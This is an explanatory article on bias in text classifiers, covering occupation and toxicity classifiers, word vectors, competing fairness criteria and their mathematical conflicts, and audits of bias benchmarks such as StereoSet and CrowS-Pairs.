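# Bias in text classifiers: the "lipstick on a pig" problem and the limits of definitions of bias

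## Text classifiers, groups and error rates

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, websites to catch abusive comments, and recruiters to find people in a given occupation. Classifiers often make more mistakes about some social groups than about others. Researchers call this bias, though they also use the word for several other things. They have proposed many procedures, collectively called debiasing, for lowering various measures of bias. A lower score can be misleading. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that two debiasing methods mostly hid gender bias instead of removing it.

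For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 people) down to rapper (1,406). In an invented example, the classifier has to predict the occupation of a nurse, Nancy Lee, from her biography without its opening sentence, which states her occupation. The remaining text says that she graduated from Lehigh University in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. "Surgery" is some evidence for surgeon, and "patient support" for nurse. "She" is evidence against surgeon, because only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data are women.

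*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, on a classifier for toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers had 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, each labelled by a human rater. Early versions of the classifier gave the harmless comment "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, then 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a program that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right about those comments more often than not.

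"Group" means something different in the two cases. In the biographies, it is the gender of the person described, which De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred from "he" or "she", so their data leave out anyone whom neither pronoun fits. For the comments, whose authors are unknown, a group is the set of comments that mention a particular identity.

### From words to numbers

A classifier works with numbers, so the text has to be converted into them. The crudest method, called a "bag of words", turns each biography into a list with one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the biography contains that word and a 0 if it doesn't. This method treats "surgeon" as no more related to "surgery" than to any other word.

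Word vectors repair that. A word vector (or embedding) is a list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, their textbook, start from plain counts of neighbouring words. Here are three of their words, with counts from Wikipedia for three possible neighbours:

| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
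| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |

Each row is a vector. One way to compare two of them is the dot product: multiply the entries position by position and add up. For cherry and strawberry this gives 442 × 60 = 26,520. For cherry and information it gives 40,716, which would make a cherry more like information than like a strawberry. The trouble, as Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out, is that long vectors inflate the dot product, and "information" is simply a much more common word. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

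$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The cosine between cherry and strawberry is now 0.9998, and the cosine between cherry and information is 0.018. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Practical word vectors are shorter than vectors of raw counts, often a few hundred numbers, and a program learns them from text. Their entries can be negative, so their cosines can be too. The principle is the same as for raw counts, and it applies to words about people as well as words about fruit. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than "surgeon" does, the vector for "nurse" will tend to be closer to the vector for "she".

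De-Arteaga and colleagues turned each biography into numbers by averaging the vectors of all the different words in it. Nancy Lee's biography becomes one list of numbers, an average that includes the vectors for "she" and "surgery".

### Three ways to build the classifier

The oldest of the three leaves those representations fixed and trains a small classifier on top. De-Arteaga and colleagues used logistic regression, which for each occupation multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The occupation with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights until the labels match the known occupations as well as possible. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on 258,370 biographies and held back another 99,335 for testing.

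Fine-tuning does change them. It starts with a language model that has already been pre-trained. In pre-training, the model predicts missing or upcoming words in an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers after each wrong prediction. The vector this model produces for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. The model also picks up social regularities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model trained on text where "he" often follows "The professor said that" may come to link professors with men. A developer then adds an output layer for the task and continues training on labelled examples, which alters the whole model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained model, for both the biographies and the Wikipedia comments.

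Prompting needs no further training. The user pastes in the biography, lists the 28 occupations, asks which one fits, and takes the model's answer as the label. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of the textbook, date this method to 2019 and call it a revolution, because solving a problem had until then meant labelling data and training a classifier. Dixon and colleagues could look for the source of a bias by counting how often "gay" appeared in their toxic comments, but someone who prompts a large language model usually has no task-specific training set to search.

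By late 2026 companies were selling this kind of classification as a ready-made product. Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", language models trained to pick among options, in *When the Top Answer Decides*. One is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. The customer supplies a text and a question, the model returns a probability for every option, and the customer's software acts on the most probable one. All Jev customers get the same model. Havinga found no bias measurements in the makers' documentation.

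### From score to decision

Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score high enough to act on. The best-known toxicity classifier, Jigsaw's Perspective API, gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, far more than on any real site, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers picked their thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

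The cut-off can turn a slight lean into a heavy one. Havinga had the decision models predict who had written a child's sentence that gave no clue to gender. Cloudflare's model clef-flash gave an average probability of 0.59 to "girl" rather than "boy". But software that acts on the top answer doesn't use that probability, and 89% of clef-flash's top answers that named either a girl or a boy were "girl".

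The effect of a classifier's bias also depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment with the word "gay" above the threshold. If the site deletes every comment above the threshold, people can hardly discuss the subject. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish them as they go, these comments may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes each batch all at once, the bias may make no difference to any author.

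### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a recruiter runs a classifier over 1,000 biographies of hospital staff to find the surgeons. The figures below are invented.

| | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,000 | 480 | 520 |
| Surgeons, labelled surgeon (true positives) | 152 | 128 | 24 |
| Surgeons, missed (false negatives) | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Others, labelled surgeon (false positives) | 38 | 32 | 6 |
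| Others, correctly passed over (true negatives) | 762 | 288 | 474 |
| Base rate | 20% | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 4.75% | 10% | 1.25% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The base rate is the share of people who really are surgeons, 200 / 1,000 = 20%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those 200 whom the classifier correctly labels surgeons, 152 / 200 = 76%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the 800 other people whom it wrongly labels surgeons, 38 / 800 = 4.75%. Precision is the share of the 190 people on the recruiter's list who really are surgeons, 152 / 190 = 80%.

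Even when a classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same, its precision changes with the base rate. If only 5% of the biographies were of surgeons, the same classifier's precision would drop to about 46%, so more than half of the people it labeled as surgeons would have other occupations.

The columns for men and women show a TPR gap of 20 percentage points that is not visible in the totals. A male surgeon has an 80% chance of making the list, and a female surgeon has a 60% chance. A recruiter who checked only the list would not notice this gap, because 80% of the men and 80% of the women on it are surgeons. Overall accuracy is even more misleading because it is higher for women, at 95.8%, than for men, at 86.7%. Most of the women are not surgeons, and the classifier correctly leaves them off the list. Such disagreements between measures are hard to avoid when base rates differ.

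Real gaps can be nearly as large. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a bag-of-words classifier that had access to names and pronouns, and found a TPR of 71% for male surgeons and 54.5% for female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool even more male than the profession.

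When a site classifies comments, false positives are usually the more harmful mistake. A high FPR for comments that mention gay people means that the site flags harmless remarks about them more often than harmless remarks in general. The rate also depends on the threshold. Lowering it catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that the choice of threshold can drastically change a bias measurement.

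### Upstream, downstream, and who gets hurt

All of these error rates describe a finished classifier in use. Bias of this kind is downstream bias, which researchers often call "extrinsic" in papers. Researchers measure upstream, or "intrinsic", bias inside the general-purpose model or its word vectors, before anyone uses the model for a task.

Steed and colleagues used an upstream and a downstream measure for each of their two tasks. For the biographies, the upstream measure started with the probability the model assigns to "she is a surgeon", divided by the probability it assigns to "she" when the occupation is blanked out. They did the same for "he" and took the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. A difference of zero means that naming the occupation doesn't shift the model towards either pronoun. Downstream, they compared the true positive rates for biographies with "she"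 and with "he". For the comments, they measured upstream bias by having the model complete phrases that mention a group, such as "gay person is", and scoring how negative the 20 most likely completions were. The downstream measure was the false positive rate for comments that mention the group.

Another distinction is between two kinds of harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses the term allocational harm for cases where a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. The female surgeon who never reaches the recruiter's list suffers an allocational harm. When a site deletes a man's comment because a classifier labelled his plain statement that he is gay "toxic", he arguably suffers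 an allocational harm too, and the label is also a representational harm.

Which group a model harms has to be measured. Havinga had the decision models answer yes-or-no questions about whether a person should get things like a loan, a transplant or a visa, changing only the person's stated gender. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer, so the allocational harm would fall on men. The difference was small, at most 1.5 percentage points on average.

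Representational harm can matter even if no decision follows from it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) makes this point with the example of stereotypes that serve to justify oppression. But much research on bias is justified by the decisions that bias could affect. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four that proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to cite hypothetical effects on later uses, such as filtering job applications, without measuring any.

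That argument depends on a link between the two measurements, but it is unclear whether lowering a bias score makes the decisions people receive less unequal. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a standard upstream score for word vectors with gaps in classifiers' decisions, and found that the two rose together only in very restricted settings. A developer may reduce the pronoun score for "surgeon" to zero, and the classifier may still miss 16 of the 40 women.

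## What researchers mean by "bias"

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it tends to miss the true value in one direction, whether or not it harms anyone. When applied to computer systems, the word took on a moral sense. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace this sense to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 reserved "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Researchers can use the moral sense to explain why a paper on text classifiers matters, then measure a difference between two numbers, which is much closer to the statistical sense.

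Blodgett and colleagues argue in their 2020 survey that calling a system's behaviour biased condemns it, so anyone who measures bias has already decided that some behaviour is harmful. They say researchers should state which behaviour is harmful, whom it hurts, in what way, and why this is wrong. Otherwise nobody can check whether a bias measurement has anything to do with the harm. They conclude that most papers don't engage seriously with what bias is.

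If the worry is that a writing assistant keeps turning surgeons into men, the pronoun score for "surgeon" comes close to measuring the harm itself. But the score can be a poor measure of whether female surgeons lose out on jobs. To measure that, someone has to count the surgeons a recruiter's classifier misses.

### What the survey counted

Blodgett and colleagues searched papers up to May 2020 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, for "bias" and "fairness". They also followed citations to and from the papers they found, and checked conferences in neighbouring fields. Of the 146 papers in the final set, 54 dealt with word vectors and similar representations and 17 with hate speech detection. The researchers sorted the papers twice, by the harm stated as the motivation and by the harm the technique could measure or reduce. A paper could fall into several categories.

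| | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair share of jobs, credit and the like (allocational) | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotypes | 50 | 58 |
| Representational harm of any other kind | 52 | 43 |
| Output that depends on language typical of some group | 47 | 42 |
| No clear harm given | 23 | 0 |
| None of these, because the paper is a survey or framework | 20 | 20 |

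The most damaging gap is in the first row, where more papers named the harm as a motive than addressed it with their techniques. Stereotyping showed the reverse, perhaps because a stereotype is easier to measure than a lost job. In 16% of the papers, the motive combined the two kinds of harm, usually by treating lost jobs as a later effect of stereotypes.

The evidence for "most papers" is weaker. About 32% of the papers showed no apparent moral concern, often focusing on accuracy instead, and 16% gave a vague motive or none, but neither share is a majority. The claim that even clearly motivated papers often fail to say who is hurt and how rests on quotations. These are telling, such as one paper's warning of "problematic biases" in hiring tools with no further explanation. The gap between 30 and 4 doesn't depend on the quotations, but a sceptic could ask how they were chosen.

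Ghosh and Wilson repeated the survey on 189 papers published over ten years in four leading venues. They found no working definition of bias in 155 of them (82%), and 94 of those 155 had appeared in the previous five years, after the first survey. They counted papers that define bias only by a formula as having no definition, which is a strict standard, and whether a formula is enough is disputed. Only 20 of the 189 papers included advice on using their findings in real systems.

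### Three things called "racial bias"

Blodgett and colleagues give three examples of what researchers had called "racial bias", treating the term as self-explanatory. Using a word association test, researchers found that names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words in some word vectors than names common among European Americans do. Some sentiment classifiers, which score how positive or negative a text is, change their score when only the name in a sentence changes. Some toxicity classifiers score tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them.

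These behaviours hurt different people. The word vectors portray a group negatively, but they don't deprive any particular person of anything until someone builds a product on them. The sentiment scores could hurt the person a text is about, such as an employee whose firm scores customers' comments about staff. The toxicity scores hurt the author, whose tweet may be removed. Fixing one problem may not fix the others. For example, a classifier that ignored names could still give worse scores to text written in a particular dialect.

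Even the six papers on African-American English that the survey discusses differ. Four report that tools for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging work less well on the dialect. The two on toxicity also explain why that matters: high toxicity scores may spread a low opinion of the dialect, get its speakers' posts removed more often, and push them to change how they write. Researchers can use each of these reasons to decide what to look for. They can count removed posts by dialect. They would probably learn about the effort of writing differently only by asking the speakers, and Blodgett and colleagues recommend starting from the experience of the people affected.

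"Language (Technology) is Power" (2020) argues that even two 2019 studies of racial bias in toxicity classifiers overlook the history of discrimination against African-American English. Its speakers already face penalties in schools, the housing market and courtrooms because others hear the dialect as bad English. A classifier that rates the dialect as more toxic adds to that injustice, so on this view its errors are worse than an equal number of errors on, say, technical jargon.

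### Whether a score measures what its name promises

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' measurement methods to fairness in computing. Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, which they call constructs. For example, a researcher infers socioeconomic status from something observable, such as income, and has to argue that the inference is sound. A measure is valid if it captures the construct, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives much the same result. Bathroom scales that always show three kilograms too much are reliable but not valid.

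Validity comes in several kinds, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises from Jacobs and Wallach's work. Applied to a score for gender bias, they become practical checks:

- Content validity: the score covers every relevant aspect of gender bias. A score built only on occupations doesn't.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measures of gender bias.
- Discriminant validity: it doesn't pick up something else, such as how common a word is.
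- Predictive validity: it predicts what it ought to predict, such as a gap in a classifier's true positive rates.

Upstream bias scores lack predictive validity because they are only weakly linked to classifiers' decisions. The most thorough check of content validity was an audit of the sentences used to compute some popular scores.

### The audit of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), Nangia, Vania and colleagues had crowdworkers write 1,508 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair more stereotyping than the other. One pair has a sentence claiming that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics and another claiming the same of people who live in mansions. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model assigns the more stereotyping sentence a higher probability. StereoSet, also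 from 2020, usually keeps the group fixed and changes what the sentence says about it. A score of 50% is meant to be ideal on both benchmarks.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited these two benchmarks and two others, WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a program links "he" and "she" to the right person in a sentence about occupations. They listed flaws to look for and checked about 100 pairs from each benchmark for them.

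| | Pairs with no flaw | Pairs with no flaw beyond basic slips |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, follow-on sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic slips include typos, bad grammar and changing two things at once. The right-hand column leaves out these slips. Even then, at least nine in ten pairs in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have a problem, so the auditors weren't just failing pairs over punctuation.

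The title comes from a StereoSet item filed under race. The item opens with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon (misspelt) and continues with an exchange student who stars either in art shows and drama or on the football team. Norwegian is a nationality, salmon are not a social group, and the stereotype is hard to identify. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a bet on a Scottish horse with a bet on an American one. Another describes Vince as poor in one sentence and rich in the other, and both continue "so he had very little money".

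An editor separately reviewed the same samples and recorded how common each flaw was. In 39% of StereoSet's single-sentence pairs, the two alternatives weren't comparable, such as "lawyers" and "black people". In 33% of the CrowS-Pairs sample, neither sentence was really more stereotyping than the other. About a third of the pairs in each sample didn't read like anything a person would write.

Some problems with bias tests can't be fixed by correcting the wording of their sentences. StereoSet can compare "the mother was caring" with "the mother was mean", but the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers. A test can't detect that belief unless it swaps "mother" for "father".

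It is also unclear why a score of 50% should mean that a model is unbiased. The editor found that in about 10% of the sampled CrowS-Pairs, one sentence was much less plausible than the other. Suppose the implausible sentence is always the less stereotyping one, as in the Vince example. A model that had no stereotypes but could judge plausibility would choose the stereotyping sentence in those pairs and split the other 90% evenly, so it would score 10 + 45 = 55% and look biased.

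The *CrowS-Pairs* project accepted the criticism and warns on its page that the data "may not be a good indicator of the presence of social biases" in language models.

### The same benchmarks in 2026

Five years later, researchers still use both benchmarks to show that debiasing works. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method moved the CrowS-Pairs gender score of BERT, an older pre-trained model, from 58.01 to 50.00, which it treats as the ideal. *DebiasRAG* (2026) calls StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs standard bias benchmarks, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses StereoSet with 50% as the target. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) mentions the audit's criticisms of CrowS-Pairs but still uses it because of its "continued widespread use".

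Lan and colleagues' comparison contains a test of convergent validity, though they don't present it as one. INLP, an older method that strips gender information from a model's representations, improves BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 58 to 51, but worsens it on StereoSet from 60 to 67. Another method, based on ChatGPT, comes within two points of the ideal on CrowS-Pairs, but its StereoSet gender score of 72 is the worst in the comparison. Lan and colleagues attribute such results to inconsistent methods. After the audit, it is at least as plausible that the two benchmarks don't measure the same thing. If so, a score of 50.00 shows little more than that BERT leans neither way on one collection of mostly flawed sentences.

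### Treating every group the same

Cleaner sentences would not remove the assumption that an unbiased model treats groups identically. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless et al., 2023) reviewed 77 papers proposing bias tests and found that many relied on unstated assumptions about what a language model ought to do. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) examined the assumption of identical treatment and classed 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models as rewarding models that ignore differences between groups.

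Ignoring a difference is sometimes a mistake. In one test question, a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and the model must say whether the shop may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, a hijab, or either. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the correct answer is the baseball cap, and a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

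Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, 1,000 questions call for treating two groups differently and 1,000 for treating them the same. Four sets are descriptive, with factual answers about law, asylum, religion and occupations. The other four are normative, meaning that the right answer depends on values, for example which of two jokes is more harmful. Let *A* be the number of questions of the "different" kind for which the model picks the right group, and *W* the number of the "same" kind for which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

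$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

DiffAware works like a true positive rate, and CtxtAware works like precision. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should pick one, and wrongly singles out a group 200 times on other questions. It scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores a third on both, and always answering "the same" scores zero.

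In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had near-perfect scores of 0.95 or more on two popular older benchmarks, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. The researchers also tried four common debiasing prompts, such as an instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes, on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. For example, a model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answer that they were not after being told to be fair.

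Newer models still have this problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative sets on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's DiffAware scores were 17%, 27%, 77% and 40%. After they asked it to reconsider its first answer, the scores dropped to 1%, 12%, 25% and 12%, averaged over three wordings of the request, one of which merely repeated the question. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to reason.

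Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. So they had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering. On questions about affirmative action, this raised Luna's DiffAware score from 77% to 90%. But the accuracy figures imply that its share of correct answers on the "same" questions fell from 44% to 14%, so the model had mostly become more likely to treat groups differently, whether or not it should.

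The normative questions are easy to dispute. In one, the correct answer is to favour a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, which an opponent of affirmative action would mark wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this and tell users to choose the question sets whose values they share. The factual questions are much harder to dispute, and they are enough to show that identical treatment fails as a general definition of fairness.

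Requiring the same output when only the group mentioned in a text changes can still be right for a particular classifier. An occupation classifier, for example, should not treat a surgeon's biography differently because it says "she". The rule is less clearly right for comment moderation. In one of the questions, a joke about Africans having to borrow money for food counts as more harmful than the same joke about Europeans. A moderator who agrees will want the two jokes to get different toxicity scores, but a test that swaps the groups and requires equal scores will report the difference as bias.

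### The case for simple measures

Defenders of simple scores can reply that the field needed them to get started. Nangia and colleagues offered *CrowS-Pairs* as a way to track progress, and used it to show that all three widely used models they tested favoured stereotypes in every category. A common score lets researchers compare methods, and they can easily swap one group for another thousands of times. Among the critics, Blodgett and colleagues acknowledge that the early papers laid "vital groundwork", and *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* raises the concern that its criticism might discourage people from testing their models at all.

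This is a convincing defence of crude tests for finding problems. Nobody needs a theory of social hierarchy to see that something is wrong when a classifier gives "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The argument is also a fair answer to the survey's most demanding recommendations, since few research teams could work closely with every affected community before measuring bias.

A crude test is better evidence that a model may be biased than that it has been debiased. A bad result is a reason to look further, but a good result may only mean that the test missed the problem, and the debiasing papers of 2026 rely on good results. Even researchers who need a simple measure should state the harm, which takes a paragraph. Some simple measures are also tied to a harm. For example, counting the female surgeons a classifier misses takes no more mathematics than counting the sentences a model scores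 higher, though it does require real biographies with known occupations and a researcher willing to say that being missed is the harm.

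## Bias as unequal error rates, and why the definitions conflict

Counting the surgeons a classifier misses gives one number for men and another for women. Calling the classifier biased also requires deciding that these two numbers should be equal, rather than, say, the shares of men and women who make the recruiter's list. Researchers have proposed dozens of such rules. The table lists five and applies them where possible to the 1,000 invented hospital biographies. $Y=1$ means that a person really has the label, $\hat Y=1$ means that the classifier gives it, $A$ is the group and $S$ is the score.

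| Criterion | Must be the same for every group *a* | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)$ | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1, A=a)$, the TPR | 80% | 60% |
| Equalized odds | the TPR and also $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0, A=a)$, the FPR | 80%; 10% | 60%; 1.25% |
| Equal precision | $P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1, A=a)$ | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration | $P(Y=1\mid S=s, A=a)$, for every score *s* | – | – |

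Demographic parity addresses the complaint that too few members of a group are on the list, whatever the reason. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to it. A recruiter could satisfy it by listing qualified men and randomly chosen women, as long as the percentages matched. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier, because that classifier would list 33.3% of the men and 7.7% of the women. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, mentions hiring and admissions as settings that suit demographic parity better, since the law may call for equal proportions there.

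Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, which addresses cases where a classifier is more likely to miss a female surgeon than a male one. Equalized odds also covers people who get a label they don't deserve, such as someone whose harmless comment a site deletes. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria.

Equal precision means that a predicted label is equally likely to be correct for each group. If 80% of the men on the list were surgeons but only 50% of the women, the recruiter would have a reason to distrust the women's entries, which would hurt the women who really were surgeons. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that balancing a test set changes the measured precision gap, because precision rises with the base rate. In the hospital example, adding female surgeons until the women's base rate matched the men's would raise precision for women from 80% to 96%.

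Calibration is the equivalent of equal precision for people who work with scores, such as moderators. Among comments that score 0.7, the same share should be toxic whichever group they mention. In a stricter version, that share must also be 70%. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still produce unequal precision once someone sets a threshold. Suppose scores are accurate probabilities and everyone above the threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If 80 of the 100 men above the threshold score 0.9 but only 20 of the 100 women do, precision is 84% for the men and 66% for the women.

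### Why the rates can't all match

Equal TPRs, equal FPRs and equal precision are all desirable, but when base rates differ between groups, it is almost always mathematically impossible to have all three at once.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Of these, *Np* truly have the label, and the classifier finds *Np* × TPR of them. At a given precision, the number of false positives must be *Np* × TPR × (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who lack the label gives

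$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{TPR}$$

Once the base rate, the precision and the TPR are fixed, the FPR is fixed too.

Suppose a classifier flags harmful comments, and it is run on 1,000 comments about each of two religions. The base rates of harmful comments are 30% and 10%, and TPR and precision are 80% for both groups. In the first group, the classifier flags 240 of the 300 harmful comments. For precision to be 80%, it must also flag 60 of the 700 harmless ones, an FPR of 8.6%. In the second group, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful comments and 20 of the 900 harmless ones, an FPR of 2.2%. Harmless comments about the first religion are therefore almost four times as likely to be flagged.

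A developer can only choose which rate will differ between the groups. In each cell below, the first figure is for the group with the 30% base rate.

| What differs | TPR | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rates | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 8.6%, 2.2% |
| True positive rates | 21%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 2.2%, 2.2% |
| Precision | 80%, 80% | 87%, 64% | 5%, 5% |

In the second row, the classifier now misses four in five true cases in the first group. Even if it found every true case in the second group, the first group's TPR could only rise to 26%.

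Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The same arithmetic applies to text classifiers. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

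A more accurate classifier would not fully settle such a dispute. When two groups have equal TPR and precision, the ratio of their FPRs depends only on their base rates. With base rates of 30% and 10%, raising TPR and precision to 95% cuts the FPRs to 2.1% and 0.6%, but the first group's FPR is still almost four times the second's.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the classifier only has to avoid false positives, since both FPRs are then zero even if it misses some true cases.

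Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They asked for the strict version of calibration and for two kinds of balance: people who truly have the label should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. Call these two averages *y* and *x*. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

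$$p = p\,y+(1-p)\,x,\quad\text{or}\quad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on the source of the scores, so it also applies to a human recruiter who estimates probabilities.

### One name for several criteria

Papers on bias sometimes use the same name for different formulas, so readers should check the formula each time. Chouldechova uses "predictive parity" for equal precision. The main text of *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* does the same, but its appendix defines the term as equal false positive rates and then uses the difference in precision as its measure. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) uses the term for equal precision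 and, shortly afterwards, for equal accuracy.

A classifier with 80% precision in both groups but FPRs of 8.6% and 2.2% satisfies "predictive parity" if the term means equal precision, and fails it if the term means equal FPRs. "Equalized odds" has a similar problem. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a toxicity test that compares only FPRs. Anyone who reports a gap can avoid this confusion by naming the rate.

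### Is the conflict serious in practice?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the definitions can often be satisfied together in practice, because few people need the rates to match exactly. They counted the combinations of true positive rate, false positive rate and precision that two groups could have if each measure differed between the groups by no more than a set tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 percentage points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, they found plenty of combinations as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

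Even with base rates of 30% and 10%, it is just about possible to keep every gap within five points. If the TPRs are 77.5% and 82.5% and the precisions are 82.5% and 77.5%, the FPRs are 7.0% and 2.7%. But people in the first group who should not get the label are still 2.6 times as likely to get it as those in the second. A five-point gap is small for TPRs near 80% but large for FPRs below 10%, so a site mainly worried about false positives would do better to limit the ratio of the FPRs.

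Bell and colleagues also looked for fair lists of people in five real datasets. For one employment task, where base rates ran from 42% to 50% across racial groups, lists of any length could meet all three tolerances. For results in a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, no list of any length could. The search program used the correct answers to pick the lists, so these tests can show that a fair list exists, but not that a classifier could find it from the information it has.

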